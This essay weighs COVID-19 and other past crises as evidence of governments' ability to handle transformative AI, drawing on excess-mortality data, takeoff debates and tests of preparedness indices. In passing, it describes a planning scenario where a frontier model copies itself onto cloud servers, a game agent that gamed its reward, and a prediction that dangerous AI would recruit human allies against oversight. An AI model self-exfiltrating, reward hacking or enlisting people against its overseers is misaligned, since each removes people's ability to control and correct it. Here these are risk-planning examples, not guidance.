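# Past crises as evidence of how governments will handle transformative AI

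## What the question asks and how a past crisis can count as evidence

The way governments have handled pandemics, bank failures and dangerous technologies is among the few pieces of hard evidence about how they might handle advanced artificial intelligence. People who expect governments to fail usually point to COVID-19, while more hopeful people point to the year 2000 computer bug, the ozone layer or the bank rescues of 2008. Both groups use how governments performed in an old emergency to predict how they will perform in a new one, and it isn't obvious when that works.

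COVID-19 shows the difficulty. In October 2019 a group of health-security experts published the first Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which rates 195 countries' readiness for epidemics from 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, against an average of slightly over 40, as the infectious-disease centre CIDRAP reported in *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Within months both countries faced COVID-19, and neither handled it as well as its rank suggested.

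The usual measure of this is excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. For 2020 and 2021 together, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 179.3 excess deaths per 100,000 people in the United States, 126.8 in Britain, 4.4 in South Korea and 120.3 worldwide. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Britain's rate was close to the average for high-income countries, 125.8, and below Western Europe's 140.0, but its second place out of 195 had suggested a better than average result. All these figures are estimates. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, a World Health Organization team (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put American excess deaths at 932,000, compared with 1.13 million in the other analysis. The team warned against ranking countries by such estimates,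 partly because some populations are much older than others.

### Transformative AI and takeoff

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and many people still use that definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also offered more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a change. It need not resemble a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes all four definitions then in use as somewhat ambiguous. For judging governments, it is enough to define transformative AI as AI that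 changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

How much time governments would have is a separate question, discussed under the name "takeoff". In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years, with visible steps along the way. In a fast takeoff, it does so within months or less. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff in measurable terms, as one in which world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

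Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the gentler scenario, still includes four years of growth at around six times the normal pace. At growth of about 3% a year, world output doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Nick Bostrom had earlier reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people hear "long" when the term means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date.

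By Christiano's measure, the industrial revolution was slow too. The research group AI Impacts searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for any time when the economy doubled without first completing a doubling that took at most four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, where the data are thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nonetheless expects AI to break the pattern. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he predicted that growth would stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently capable system abruptly ended the world.

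This disagreement matters for what past crises can show. A slow takeoff leaves room for warning shots, which are harmful but survivable events that show a larger danger is real. Some of these might also be focusing events, rare and visible shocks that draw attention and briefly make policy change possible. Governments that responded badly at first would get a second chance. In a fast takeoff, they would have only what they had prepared beforehand, so a long history of recovering from early mistakes would offer little reassurance. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) goes further, arguing that earlier safety regimes learned to coordinate through experience, but that growing severity and shrinking response times make this undesirable or infeasible.

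### Five tasks

Institutional competence is how well public bodies notice a threat, decide what to do, carry it out, coordinate with others and learn afterwards. A government can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

Noticing means recognizing that a threat is serious while there is still time to act on it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic found that the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all failed to appreciate the scale of the danger in early 2020. Deciding means choosing a course and committing to it. The inquiry concluded that a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one.

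Delivering means carrying out the decision. One of the first defences against an epidemic is to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Britain had no system for this that could grow quickly when the virus arrived. Coordinating means working with other governments, agencies and companies. The inquiry judged that an earlier, better-coordinated response would have protected more people. Learning means doing better the next time. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, argued that the pandemic boded ill for AI, but a follow-up credits governments with generally moving faster against the Omicron variant than they had against the original virus.

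Planning for AI crises involves the same tasks. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine that an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, such as the power to order a shutdown. These questions cover noticing, deciding, coordinating and delivering, in a different order. They leave out learning, perhaps because the scenario is a single event.

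Their method, capability-based planning, means preparing the powers and skills that many scenarios need, rather than planning for the most likely one. They also distinguish a capability, a specific thing a government must be able to do, from capacity, how much of that ability it has. Past crises are evidence about capacity because they show what a state could actually do at the time.

### Three questions that people run together

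The claim that COVID-19 proves governments can't be trusted with AI could rest on any of three ideas, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Treating past crises as evidence could mean that a particular government's record predicts how it will handle the next one. Testing this requires following the same government through several crises. In the pandemic, for example, Britain was late to lock down in the spring of 2020, and the following winter it delayed acting against the Alpha variant, partly because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". That is decent evidence of how the same ministers would handle a third wave, but much weaker evidence of how Britain would handle AI years later, with different ministers and officials and perhaps new laws that Parliament passed because of the earlier failure.

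Or it could mean that nobody can tell in advance which countries will cope. The evidence here is a comparison between countries' preparedness scores, which rate their capacity to handle an emergency before it happens, and what later happened. A score could rank countries correctly even if all of them did badly. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* uses this distinction to defend the index, saying its main finding had been that no country was fully prepared, including the top scorer.

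On the most ambitious reading, governments in general have a success rate that a forecaster could apply to AI. Any such average looks uninformative when South Korea had 4.4 excess deaths per 100,000 and the United States had 179.3. It may also be the wrong average, because companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so how those two governments act could matter more for AI than how the other 190 or so do.

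Evidence on one reading of the question doesn't settle the others. For example, if the scores were worthless, we still wouldn't know whether Washington tends to repeat its own mistakes.

### How far one case should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance, a made-up figure, that governments will handle transformative AI well, and governments then handle COVID-19 badly. To work out how much to change that forecast, the forecaster also needs to estimate how likely that failure was if governments are going to handle AI well, and how likely it was if they are not.

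Suppose the chance of governments failing on COVID-19 was 50% if they will handle AI well and 80% if they won't. Out of 100 imagined worlds, governments will handle AI well in 30, and they fail on COVID-19 in 15 of those. They also fail in 56 of the other 70. The real world is one of the 71 where they fail, and 15 out of 71 is about 21%. The belief that governments will handle AI well therefore falls from 30% to 21%, which is a real change but far from conclusive.

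Now suppose that governments able to handle AI well would have failed on COVID-19 only 20% of the time. Then governments fail in 6 of the 30 good worlds and the same 56 bad ones, so the chance that they can handle AI well is 6 out of 62, or about 10%. In general, if *p* is the starting belief, *a* the chance of failure in the good worlds and *b* the chance in the bad ones, the new belief is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

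| Chance of COVID-19 failure if governments will handle AI well | Chance if they will not | Belief after a failure | Belief if the pandemic had gone well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 63% |

All three forecasters in the table agree that governments did badly in the pandemic. They disagree about how closely performance in a pandemic is linked to performance on transformative AI, and most of the actual dispute is about that link too. The last column is a useful check on anyone who puts great weight on COVID-19, because someone who drops to 10% after a failure should have been willing to rise to 63% after a success.

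The five tasks help show where a record might carry over, but failures at several of them in one crisis are not independent evidence. Britain noticed late, decided late and lacked a way to deliver mass testing, and noticing late does a lot to cause deciding late. A careless forecaster could easily treat the five tasks as five independent failures, each with the 50% and 80% figures, which would lower the belief from 30% to about 4%.

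How well a past crisis predicts the handling of AI depends on whether the same causes would be at work. If governments failed in 2020 because ministers wait for experts and the public to agree before acting, the same habit would hurt them with AI, whereas a shortage of laboratories mostly wouldn't. The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives some evidence that the answer varies by type of threat. Existing institutions could field several of the rated capabilities for AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks at short notice. The gap in capabilities was wider for loss of control over an AI system and for a small group using AI to seize power. That would make past crises a better guide to the biological and cyber threats. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and treats the results as tentative, so the study is little more than a reason to consider each threat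 separately.

### Which cases belong in the record

To estimate a success rate from a few past cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast it. The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many such sets, and they give different answers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes comparisons of AI with fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain, nuclear fission, the internet and aviation. A forecaster who picks aviation, where regulators have made flying very safe, will be far more optimistic than one who picks climate change.

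Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and responds to critics who think the two domains are too different. The critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly digital, hard to detect, and partly in private hands. Hatz answers that the analogy can supply concepts, cautionary tales and bolder ideas even if the two aren't closely alike. That seems right when history is used as a source of ideas, but forecasting from history does require a close likeness. If a treaty failed in 1946 for reasons that don't apply to AI, the failure may still be instructive, but it should not lower anyone's estimate of the chance that an AI treaty will succeed.

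*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) has the same limit. It cites how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data to argue for transparency rules, but says it is not suggesting that AI companies share those motives or that AI will follow the same path. These cases support the argument for a safeguard, but they can't be used to estimate how likely AI companies are to mislead anyone.

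Comparing past crises with AI task by task eases the problem somewhat. A pandemic might resemble AI in how hard its early growth is to notice but differ completely in what governments have to deliver. Someone still has to judge each resemblance, though, and people who already know how a case turned out tend to find the resemblance that suits them.

Selection bias also distorts the record of past crises. Averted disasters leave little to remember, so the remembered record leans towards failures. Suppose governments face 20 serious threats and handle 12 of them well. If the public remembers seven of the eight failures and three of the 12 successes, the remembered success rate is 30%, while the true rate is 60%. The record can also lean towards success, because when nothing happens, an optimist can credit good work even if the government was lucky or the threat was never serious.

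When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it derived from them. Mengesha and colleagues address this problem by choosing in advance the dimensions on which scenarios should vary, such as whether a harm is intended or accidental, and then collecting a scenario for every combination. A fair set of past crises similarly needs to be chosen for what governments faced, not for how famous the outcomes became.

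COVID-19 only partly avoids the selection problem. If health officials had contained the virus in January 2020, few people outside public health would remember it, so it entered the historical record partly because containment failed. But once it had spread, almost every government had to respond, and statisticians counted or estimated deaths both in countries that did well and in those that did badly. Selection therefore affects comparisons between countries within the pandemic much less than comparisons between the pandemic and other crises.

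## The argument from COVID-19 to AI and the replies to it

People usually find slow AI takeoff reassuring because it would give governments time to respond. A few months into the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna asked whether governments would use that time, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. AI safety researchers debated this for years, mostly on the forum LessWrong, and events have since tested some of their premises.

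### Krakovna's argument

People expect slow takeoff to be safer because institutions could learn from what goes wrong with weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered all of these advantages and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments had learned some useful lessons from their experience with SARS, a related coronavirus, but those lessons didn't cover COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms. An advanced AI system might similarly differ from its weaker predecessors in a way that defeats the precautions people developed for them.

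Experts had been predicting a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western countries then had at least a month, while the virus was spreading in China, to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did not. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI because the precautions were cheap and the danger was familiar, whereas the danger from general AI is harder to picture.

In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking foolish. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people who dismiss the danger seem like prudent sceptics and people who urge early action seem to be panicking. If the public dismisses each new ability as not real AI, there may be no consensus before the danger arrives.

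She concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions became more competent first. The upheaval might bring better institutions, but old ones could also fail faster than new ones replaced them. She said the pandemic had changed her own forecast little, because the response had only mildly surprised her.

Krakovna later added examples on both sides. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading inside their borders, although experts knew by then that such bans would not work. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron, which gave her some hope because it suggested that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. If so, disasters caused by narrow AI systems might prepare governments for worse ones. SARS is a reason to doubt this, since most governments failed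 to apply its lessons to COVID-19 even though the two were fairly similar.

The computer scientist Wei Dai was more pessimistic in a comment on the essay. He predicted that AI risk would become politicized and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. He thought that making institutions more competent would then require large reforms to democratic politics. He reasoned that people would already have applied any easy fix, since political dysfunction is such a well-known problem. Krakovna replied that AI short of full generality might help improve institutions, though she was not very confident of this.

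### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but doubted that it was much evidence of how a slow takeoff would go.

One of Shah's reasons was that COVID-19 brought many new problems. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could presumably buy them from a country without the disease, but this doesn't work when every country has it. Shah expected the causes of misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend, to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, even as the effects got worse. A commenter called Raemon was surprised that anyone would expect fewer novel problems from AI than from a virus. Shah explained that he was making the comparison from perhaps two years before the point of no return, when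 people would have long experience of similar systems.

Raemon then pointed out that the worst failures of 2020 involved problems that governments already understood, and that some countries with the same information had coped well. Shah conceded the point and edited his comment to say that novelty couldn't explain the failure away.

A related worry was that some dangers might never show up in weak systems. Shah replied that this depends on what counts as having met a problem. In one well-known experiment, an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game could end up circling to collect turbo boosts and never finish the race. This can be read narrowly as a fault in one level of one game, or very broadly as a warning that AI systems do not always benefit people. Shah did not know how to decide which reading to use, and the choice matters a lot because governments could notice every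 warning and still fix only the specific faults.

Shah also objected that governments would have more time to respond to AI. Most institutions acted on COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected governments to have several years in a slow takeoff. He admitted that without an obvious crisis they may never switch to making decisions quickly. Krakovna thought the months of 2020 were a better match for a takeoff lasting months, and that slow takeoff should be compared with how ready countries were before 2020. This seems right, and it weakens Shah's point considerably, since governments had years to prepare for a coronavirus and mostly did not.

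Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would do so much economically important work before it became dangerous that nobody could overlook it. Krakovna agreed that people would notice the economic effects but doubted that they would infer the danger, since someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that the fears were overblown.

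Shah's last objection was that the aim with AI is to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous system, whereas nobody can stop all new diseases from arising. He therefore thought a fair comparison would look at how well governments had worked to prevent pandemics before anyone knew of COVID-19, and he wasn't sure they had done badly. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety.

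Shah also replied to people who forecast doom from a list of human failures. Such a forecast takes an outside view, which relies on a reference class and ignores the details of the new case. He argued that because countries reduced COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, a consistent outside view predicts that people will prevent the worst effects of AI but suffer some pretty bad ones. Shah didn't accept this reasoning himself, but *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post, relies on something like it. The post advises readers to expect the median outcome and to discount both a ban on advanced AI and extinction.

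A reader of that post objected with two imaginary forecasts. In one, the most likely outcomes are a fairly good world with partly aligned AI (48%) and a bad one with partly unaligned AI (49%). The other gives a 97% chance that AI kills everyone or worse. Both forecasts have a median outcome, but in the second it is death. How people handled COVID-19 is evidence about the competence of a typical response, but not about how much competence AI will require.

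Shah thought extinction in a slow takeoff was less than 80% likely, and probably less than 50%, simply because people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible. This estimate depends heavily on people's ability to agree on a ban.

### Gain-of-function research as a test

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions, it would not manage the much harder case of AI. Gain-of-function research makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Some people suspect that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and even that possibility makes the pandemic a warning about such work. In early 2021, Soares had been telling people worried about AI to push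 for sensible rules on biological risk as a practice run.

The biological case is easier because governments often fund the laboratories, so they could stop paying, and few people besides the researchers have much to lose. With AI, enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet Soares judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" on pandemics. He had some sympathy for the hope that sensible advisers would become more senior with time, but asked why anyone should expect them to be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

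Advocates may not have tried very hard to get gain-of-function research banned. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, noted that conferences of the effective altruism movement, from which much of this advocacy came, drew far more people interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that few of those interested in biological risk worked on preventing gain-of-function research. Another commenter, based in Britain, concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. If so, the lack of a ban was weak evidence about what governments do under pressure.

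One reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change Soares's estimate. The restriction took nearly four years. President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for such research in May 2025 and set a 120-day deadline for a better policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

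The US ban is limited. It prohibits federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, but borderline projects may still receive funding after a review that includes an independent outside body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not bind other governments, though the administration called on them to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*.

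So "approximately nothing" is no longer true of the United States, but Soares's challenge was for the world to coordinate, and that hasn't happened. People also disagree about whether the ban shows competence. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that it could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. At most, the episode shows that a government can, after six years, stop paying for research that it thinks is dangerous. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so withdrawing government funding would have little effect on it.

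Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that governments are big and uneven, so one may do well at a hard task after failing at an easier one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. He thought this was the only viable reply and suggested that it might leave about a 10% chance of sensible government action on AI. He also thought an example of governments succeeding at something harder than COVID-19 would make the reply more convincing. Other commenters offered candidates, including the year 2000 computer bug, the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied such cases and found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Advanced AI does not meet that condition, because many people want it.

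A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed that governments fail at everything. Soares thinks AI is harder than any problem governments have solved, so he would need to see a government perform better than any has before. On this view, Kokotajlo's examples are relevant only if they are about as hard as AI.

Chan offered a different reason for hope, arguing that the US government takes AI more seriously than it took COVID-19 because it sees AI as a national security issue. Another commenter replied that this might only make the government hurry to build dangerous systems before China does.

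### Warning shots that work through companies

Soares assumed that a warning shot would have to move governments to act. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had always hoped it would instead change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah agreed, and added that a visible accident would lead to more alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safeguards.

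Two other commenters estimated how much a warning shot would help. Thomas Larsen thought there was less than a 10% chance of one happening. If one did, he put the chance that researchers and companies would shift substantially towards safety at about 80%, and the chance that the shift would then be enough at about 70%, which implies about a 56% chance of success. Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would turn disaster into a good future. His estimate for all four together is about 0.7%, or 0.9% if a warning shot has already happened.

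Their questions differ slightly, since Lifland assumed the world was otherwise heading for disaster, but most of the gap between 56% and 0.9% comes from the final step. Larsen thought extra time and effort would probably solve the technical problem, while Lifland thought they almost certainly would not. Neither estimate depends much on how governments performed in 2020.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, offered to bet against Larsen's 80%. He also rejected Larsen's estimate that OpenAI had around 30 alignment researchers to about 100 working on capabilities, saying he knew of nowhere near 30 people there trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Raemon had pictured the situation in 2020 as several companies with similar technology, some as careful as New Zealand or Singapore and others without the political will to slow down. If that happens, persuading the most worried companies won't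 be enough, because a careless one can still build the dangerous system.

### How a pandemic differs from AI

Christiano is more optimistic than Soares about AI in general, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he accepted much of the pessimism about governments. He agreed that AI may become dangerous without a clear alarm, and that even if everyone recognized the risk, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

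Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who had seen governments make decisions from the inside, disagreed in the comments. Early responses to COVID-19 ranged from highly incompetent, in the United States, to quite competent, in Taiwan. Kulveit estimated that the typical response fell short of a good one by only one or two standard deviations, which would put a sensible response within human reach. He thought that several things had made the difference:

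- an adviser who understood the problem and had the politicians' ear when they panicked
- earlier experience of SARS
- how far people trusted institutions compared with their neighbours' wisdom
- technological capacity
- the government's ability to do many things at short notice

He thought the advice and the technology might be better for AI than they had been for COVID-19, and that experience with SARS would be irrelevant.

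A sceptic in the thread replied that the variation is no comfort if the good responses came mostly from advantages that governments won't have with AI. The sceptic argued that COVID-19 was the easier problem because a virus can't plan or fight back, people had met similar diseases before, and cheap, effective countermeasures existed, such as good masks for everyone and closed borders. The sceptic added that AI would divide people over everything that COVID-19 had, and over further questions such as whether AI systems have rights and who should control them.

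Kulveit disputed the claim that people find it easy to reason about a virus. He and his colleagues had made an educational game about exponential growth, and some policymakers told them that the game finally made them understand it, a year into the pandemic. He also suggested that leaders might respond more seriously to AI if they saw it as a danger to the state itself. COVID-19 harmed individuals and some businesses, but it did not threaten states, and some states gained power.

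Commenters then argued about whether Australia had done well. Some pointed to its low death rate, and others thought its closed borders and long restrictions did far more harm than good. Habryka argued that if Australia would have locked down whatever the consequences, its good early response was right by accident. This matters for forecasts because a government that handles one crisis well through a fixed habit may follow the same habit in a crisis where it is the wrong response.

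The table collects the differences that people raised in these debates, with the objections to them.

| Claimed difference | Outlook for AI | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily picture how a virus spreads and what stops it | Worse | Policymakers misjudged exponential growth anyway |
| Governments had experience of similar diseases | Worse | Weaker AI systems may provide similar experience |
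| Masks and closed borders were cheap and effective | Worse | Closed borders were costly in Australia |
| A virus does not plan or fight back | Worse | |
| AI raises more divisive political questions | Worse | |
| Large commercial interests favour AI | Worse | |
| COVID-19 did not threaten states themselves | Better | Governments that fear for their security may race |
| Governments will have years to decide about AI | Better | They also had years to prepare for a coronavirus |
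| Developers can avoid deploying dangerous AI | Better | Governments can prevent some pandemics too |
| The causes of AI failures will be familiar in time | Better | Governments failed at familiar problems in 2020 |

### The comparison in 2026

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He wrote that the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He was warning people about their jobs and said little about governments. The essay drew more than 72 million views on X alone, according to SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* (2026).

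Shumer's account bears on the disagreement between Barnett and Krakovna. Barnett was right that AI would visibly do valuable work, since Shumer says he no longer does the technical part of his job. But Shumer also complains that most people judge AI by free versions more than a year behind the paid ones, so the public can underestimate AI even when its work is visible.

John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, replied in *AI Is Not Covid*. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), he objects that COVID-19 threatened everyone at once in March 2020, while AI will affect one sector after another. The objection has some force against Shumer's opening, which recalls how the world changed within about three weeks in 2020, although the forecasts Shumer cites for office work run from one to five years. It has little force against Krakovna, whose whole argument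 is about gradual change.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, draw a lesson from the pandemic that is close to the opposite of Krakovna's, whose evidence was that governments did too little, too late. They describe the protectionist and panicked behaviour of the pandemic as poorly calibrated even for that crisis, and worry that fear of AI is pushing legislators to restrict it. Both complaints could be fair, because a government that misses less disruptive early measures may end up imposing more disruptive ones later, but they lead to very different advice about AI.

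The columnist Thomas Friedman used COVID-19 to argue for an international agreement in September 2026, just before a summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. He called the pandemic and the attacks of 11 September 2001 failures of imagination, because government experts had prepared for such events in theory but few people had pictured them happening. He wanted the United States and China to start by defending water systems, power grids and the internet together, and then to agree on limits that would stop AI systems from causing catastrophes on their own. He said he would rather be the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than the one the wolf ate. He was accepting the risk of embarrassment that Krakovna thought early action required.

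Friedman's column also offers some support for Dai's prediction about politics. It cites *New York Times* reporting that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "hoax", and that people close to him attributed this to worry that a slowdown in AI would crash the stock market and cause a recession. Dai imagined dangerous AI systems finding human allies, but in this case economic interest was enough, without any AI system seeking help. A secondhand account of one president's motives is still weak evidence that AI risk will divide the public as the pandemic did.

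## National preparedness scores tested against COVID-19 deaths

When COVID-19 arrived, two ratings of countries' readiness for epidemics already existed, and within a few months nearly every country faced the same virus. The pandemic is the closest thing to a direct test of whether anyone can measure a government's competence before a crisis. Researchers have compared the ratings with deaths in as many as 194 countries and territories. Early results suggested that higher-rated countries did worse, and some later results suggested the opposite. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers estimated deaths and which countries they compared.

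### What the two scores measure

The first edition of the GHS Index asked 140 questions about each country, according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), which reports one of the earliest tests of the index. The questions cover six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding rapidly, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes general conditions such as political stability, government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, using only public information. A country therefore gets no credit for abilities that nobody has written about, and it may get too much for plans that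 exist mainly on paper.

The other score is the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which countries volunteer for. It rates 49 indicators in 19 technical areas from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), according to *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The JEE is meant to help a country track its own progress. The WHO never meant it for ranking countries, but researchers use it that way, usually by averaging the 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" out of 100.

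Haider and colleagues think both scores should account for a population's age and health, and give more weight to political leadership and to how well national and local authorities work together. Of the five tasks, the scores measure much of noticing and delivering but very little of deciding. A government with excellent laboratories would keep most of its points even if its leaders ignored their findings.

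Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, call the index an inventory of each nation's resources and plans, and its defenders say it was never a forecast. The description is fair, but the index lists these things because they are supposed to help in an emergency. If they do, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, on average.

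### The early results

Haider and colleagues first looked at how fast countries detected the virus. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases brought from China. Those the index rated "most prepared" found their first case a median of 26 days after 31 December 2019, against 30 days for the middle group and 27 for the two "least prepared" countries. The number of infected air passengers a country could expect from China mattered much more. It alone explained 63% of the variation in timing, or 33% when the analysis included Nepal, an outlier that found a case early despite having few such passengers. The scores added almost no explanatory power. This is a weak test of a country's ability to notice an epidemic, because detecting one sick traveller is much easier.

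Higher preparedness scores were weakly associated with more reported COVID-19 deaths per million. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, on a scale from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they always rise together). The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so countries that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. After adjustment for other national characteristics, neither score predicted deaths up to July 2020, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each extra percentage point in that share went with about 10% more deaths.

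Another early study, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), ranked 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020, and averaged the four ranks. Britain, which had the index's highest score in the world for rapid response (91.9), came 35th, while New Zealand, which was 107th in the world for early detection (36.7), came first. The correlation between a country's rank on the index and its rank in the pandemic was −0.41, so countries rated better prepared tended to perform worse.

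The method exaggerates this a little. It gives New Zealand a recovery rate of 124%, which is impossible, and Britain and the Netherlands rates below 1%, probably because they weren't counting recoveries. Those low rates are part of the reason the two countries ranked last and second to last. But Britain was also 33rd on deaths, so better recovery data would not have raised its overall rank much.

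The date is a bigger problem, because by May 2020 the virus had hit some countries hard and barely reached others. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) examined 85 countries in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* and found that older populations and earlier outbreaks accounted for most of the apparent link between high scores and worse outcomes. A small unexplained link with the index's detection category remained. They concluded that the puzzle resulted largely from oversimplified analysis.

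*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven linked higher scores to higher mortality, three linked them to lower mortality, and three found no link. One study counts twice because the link it found changed direction during the pandemic. It would be a mistake to treat these results as a vote, because studies that rely on the same flawed death counts will tend to make the same error.

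### Trust and corruption

The largest early study to correct for many of these problems, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), found no link. It covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. It split each country's death toll into the number of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died, which is sensible because a country can be good at preventing infections and bad at treating them, or the reverse. It adjusted the infection rates for season, altitude, population density and income, and the death rates among the infected for age, body weight, smoking and other risks. It then compared the adjusted rates with 12 preparedness measures, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

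Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was meaningfully associated with infections or with deaths among the infected. Countries with more trust and less corruption did have fewer infections. The model implies that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if every country had had at least as much trust in other people as Denmark. Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption also had higher vaccination rates, which may be one way that trust and low corruption helped.

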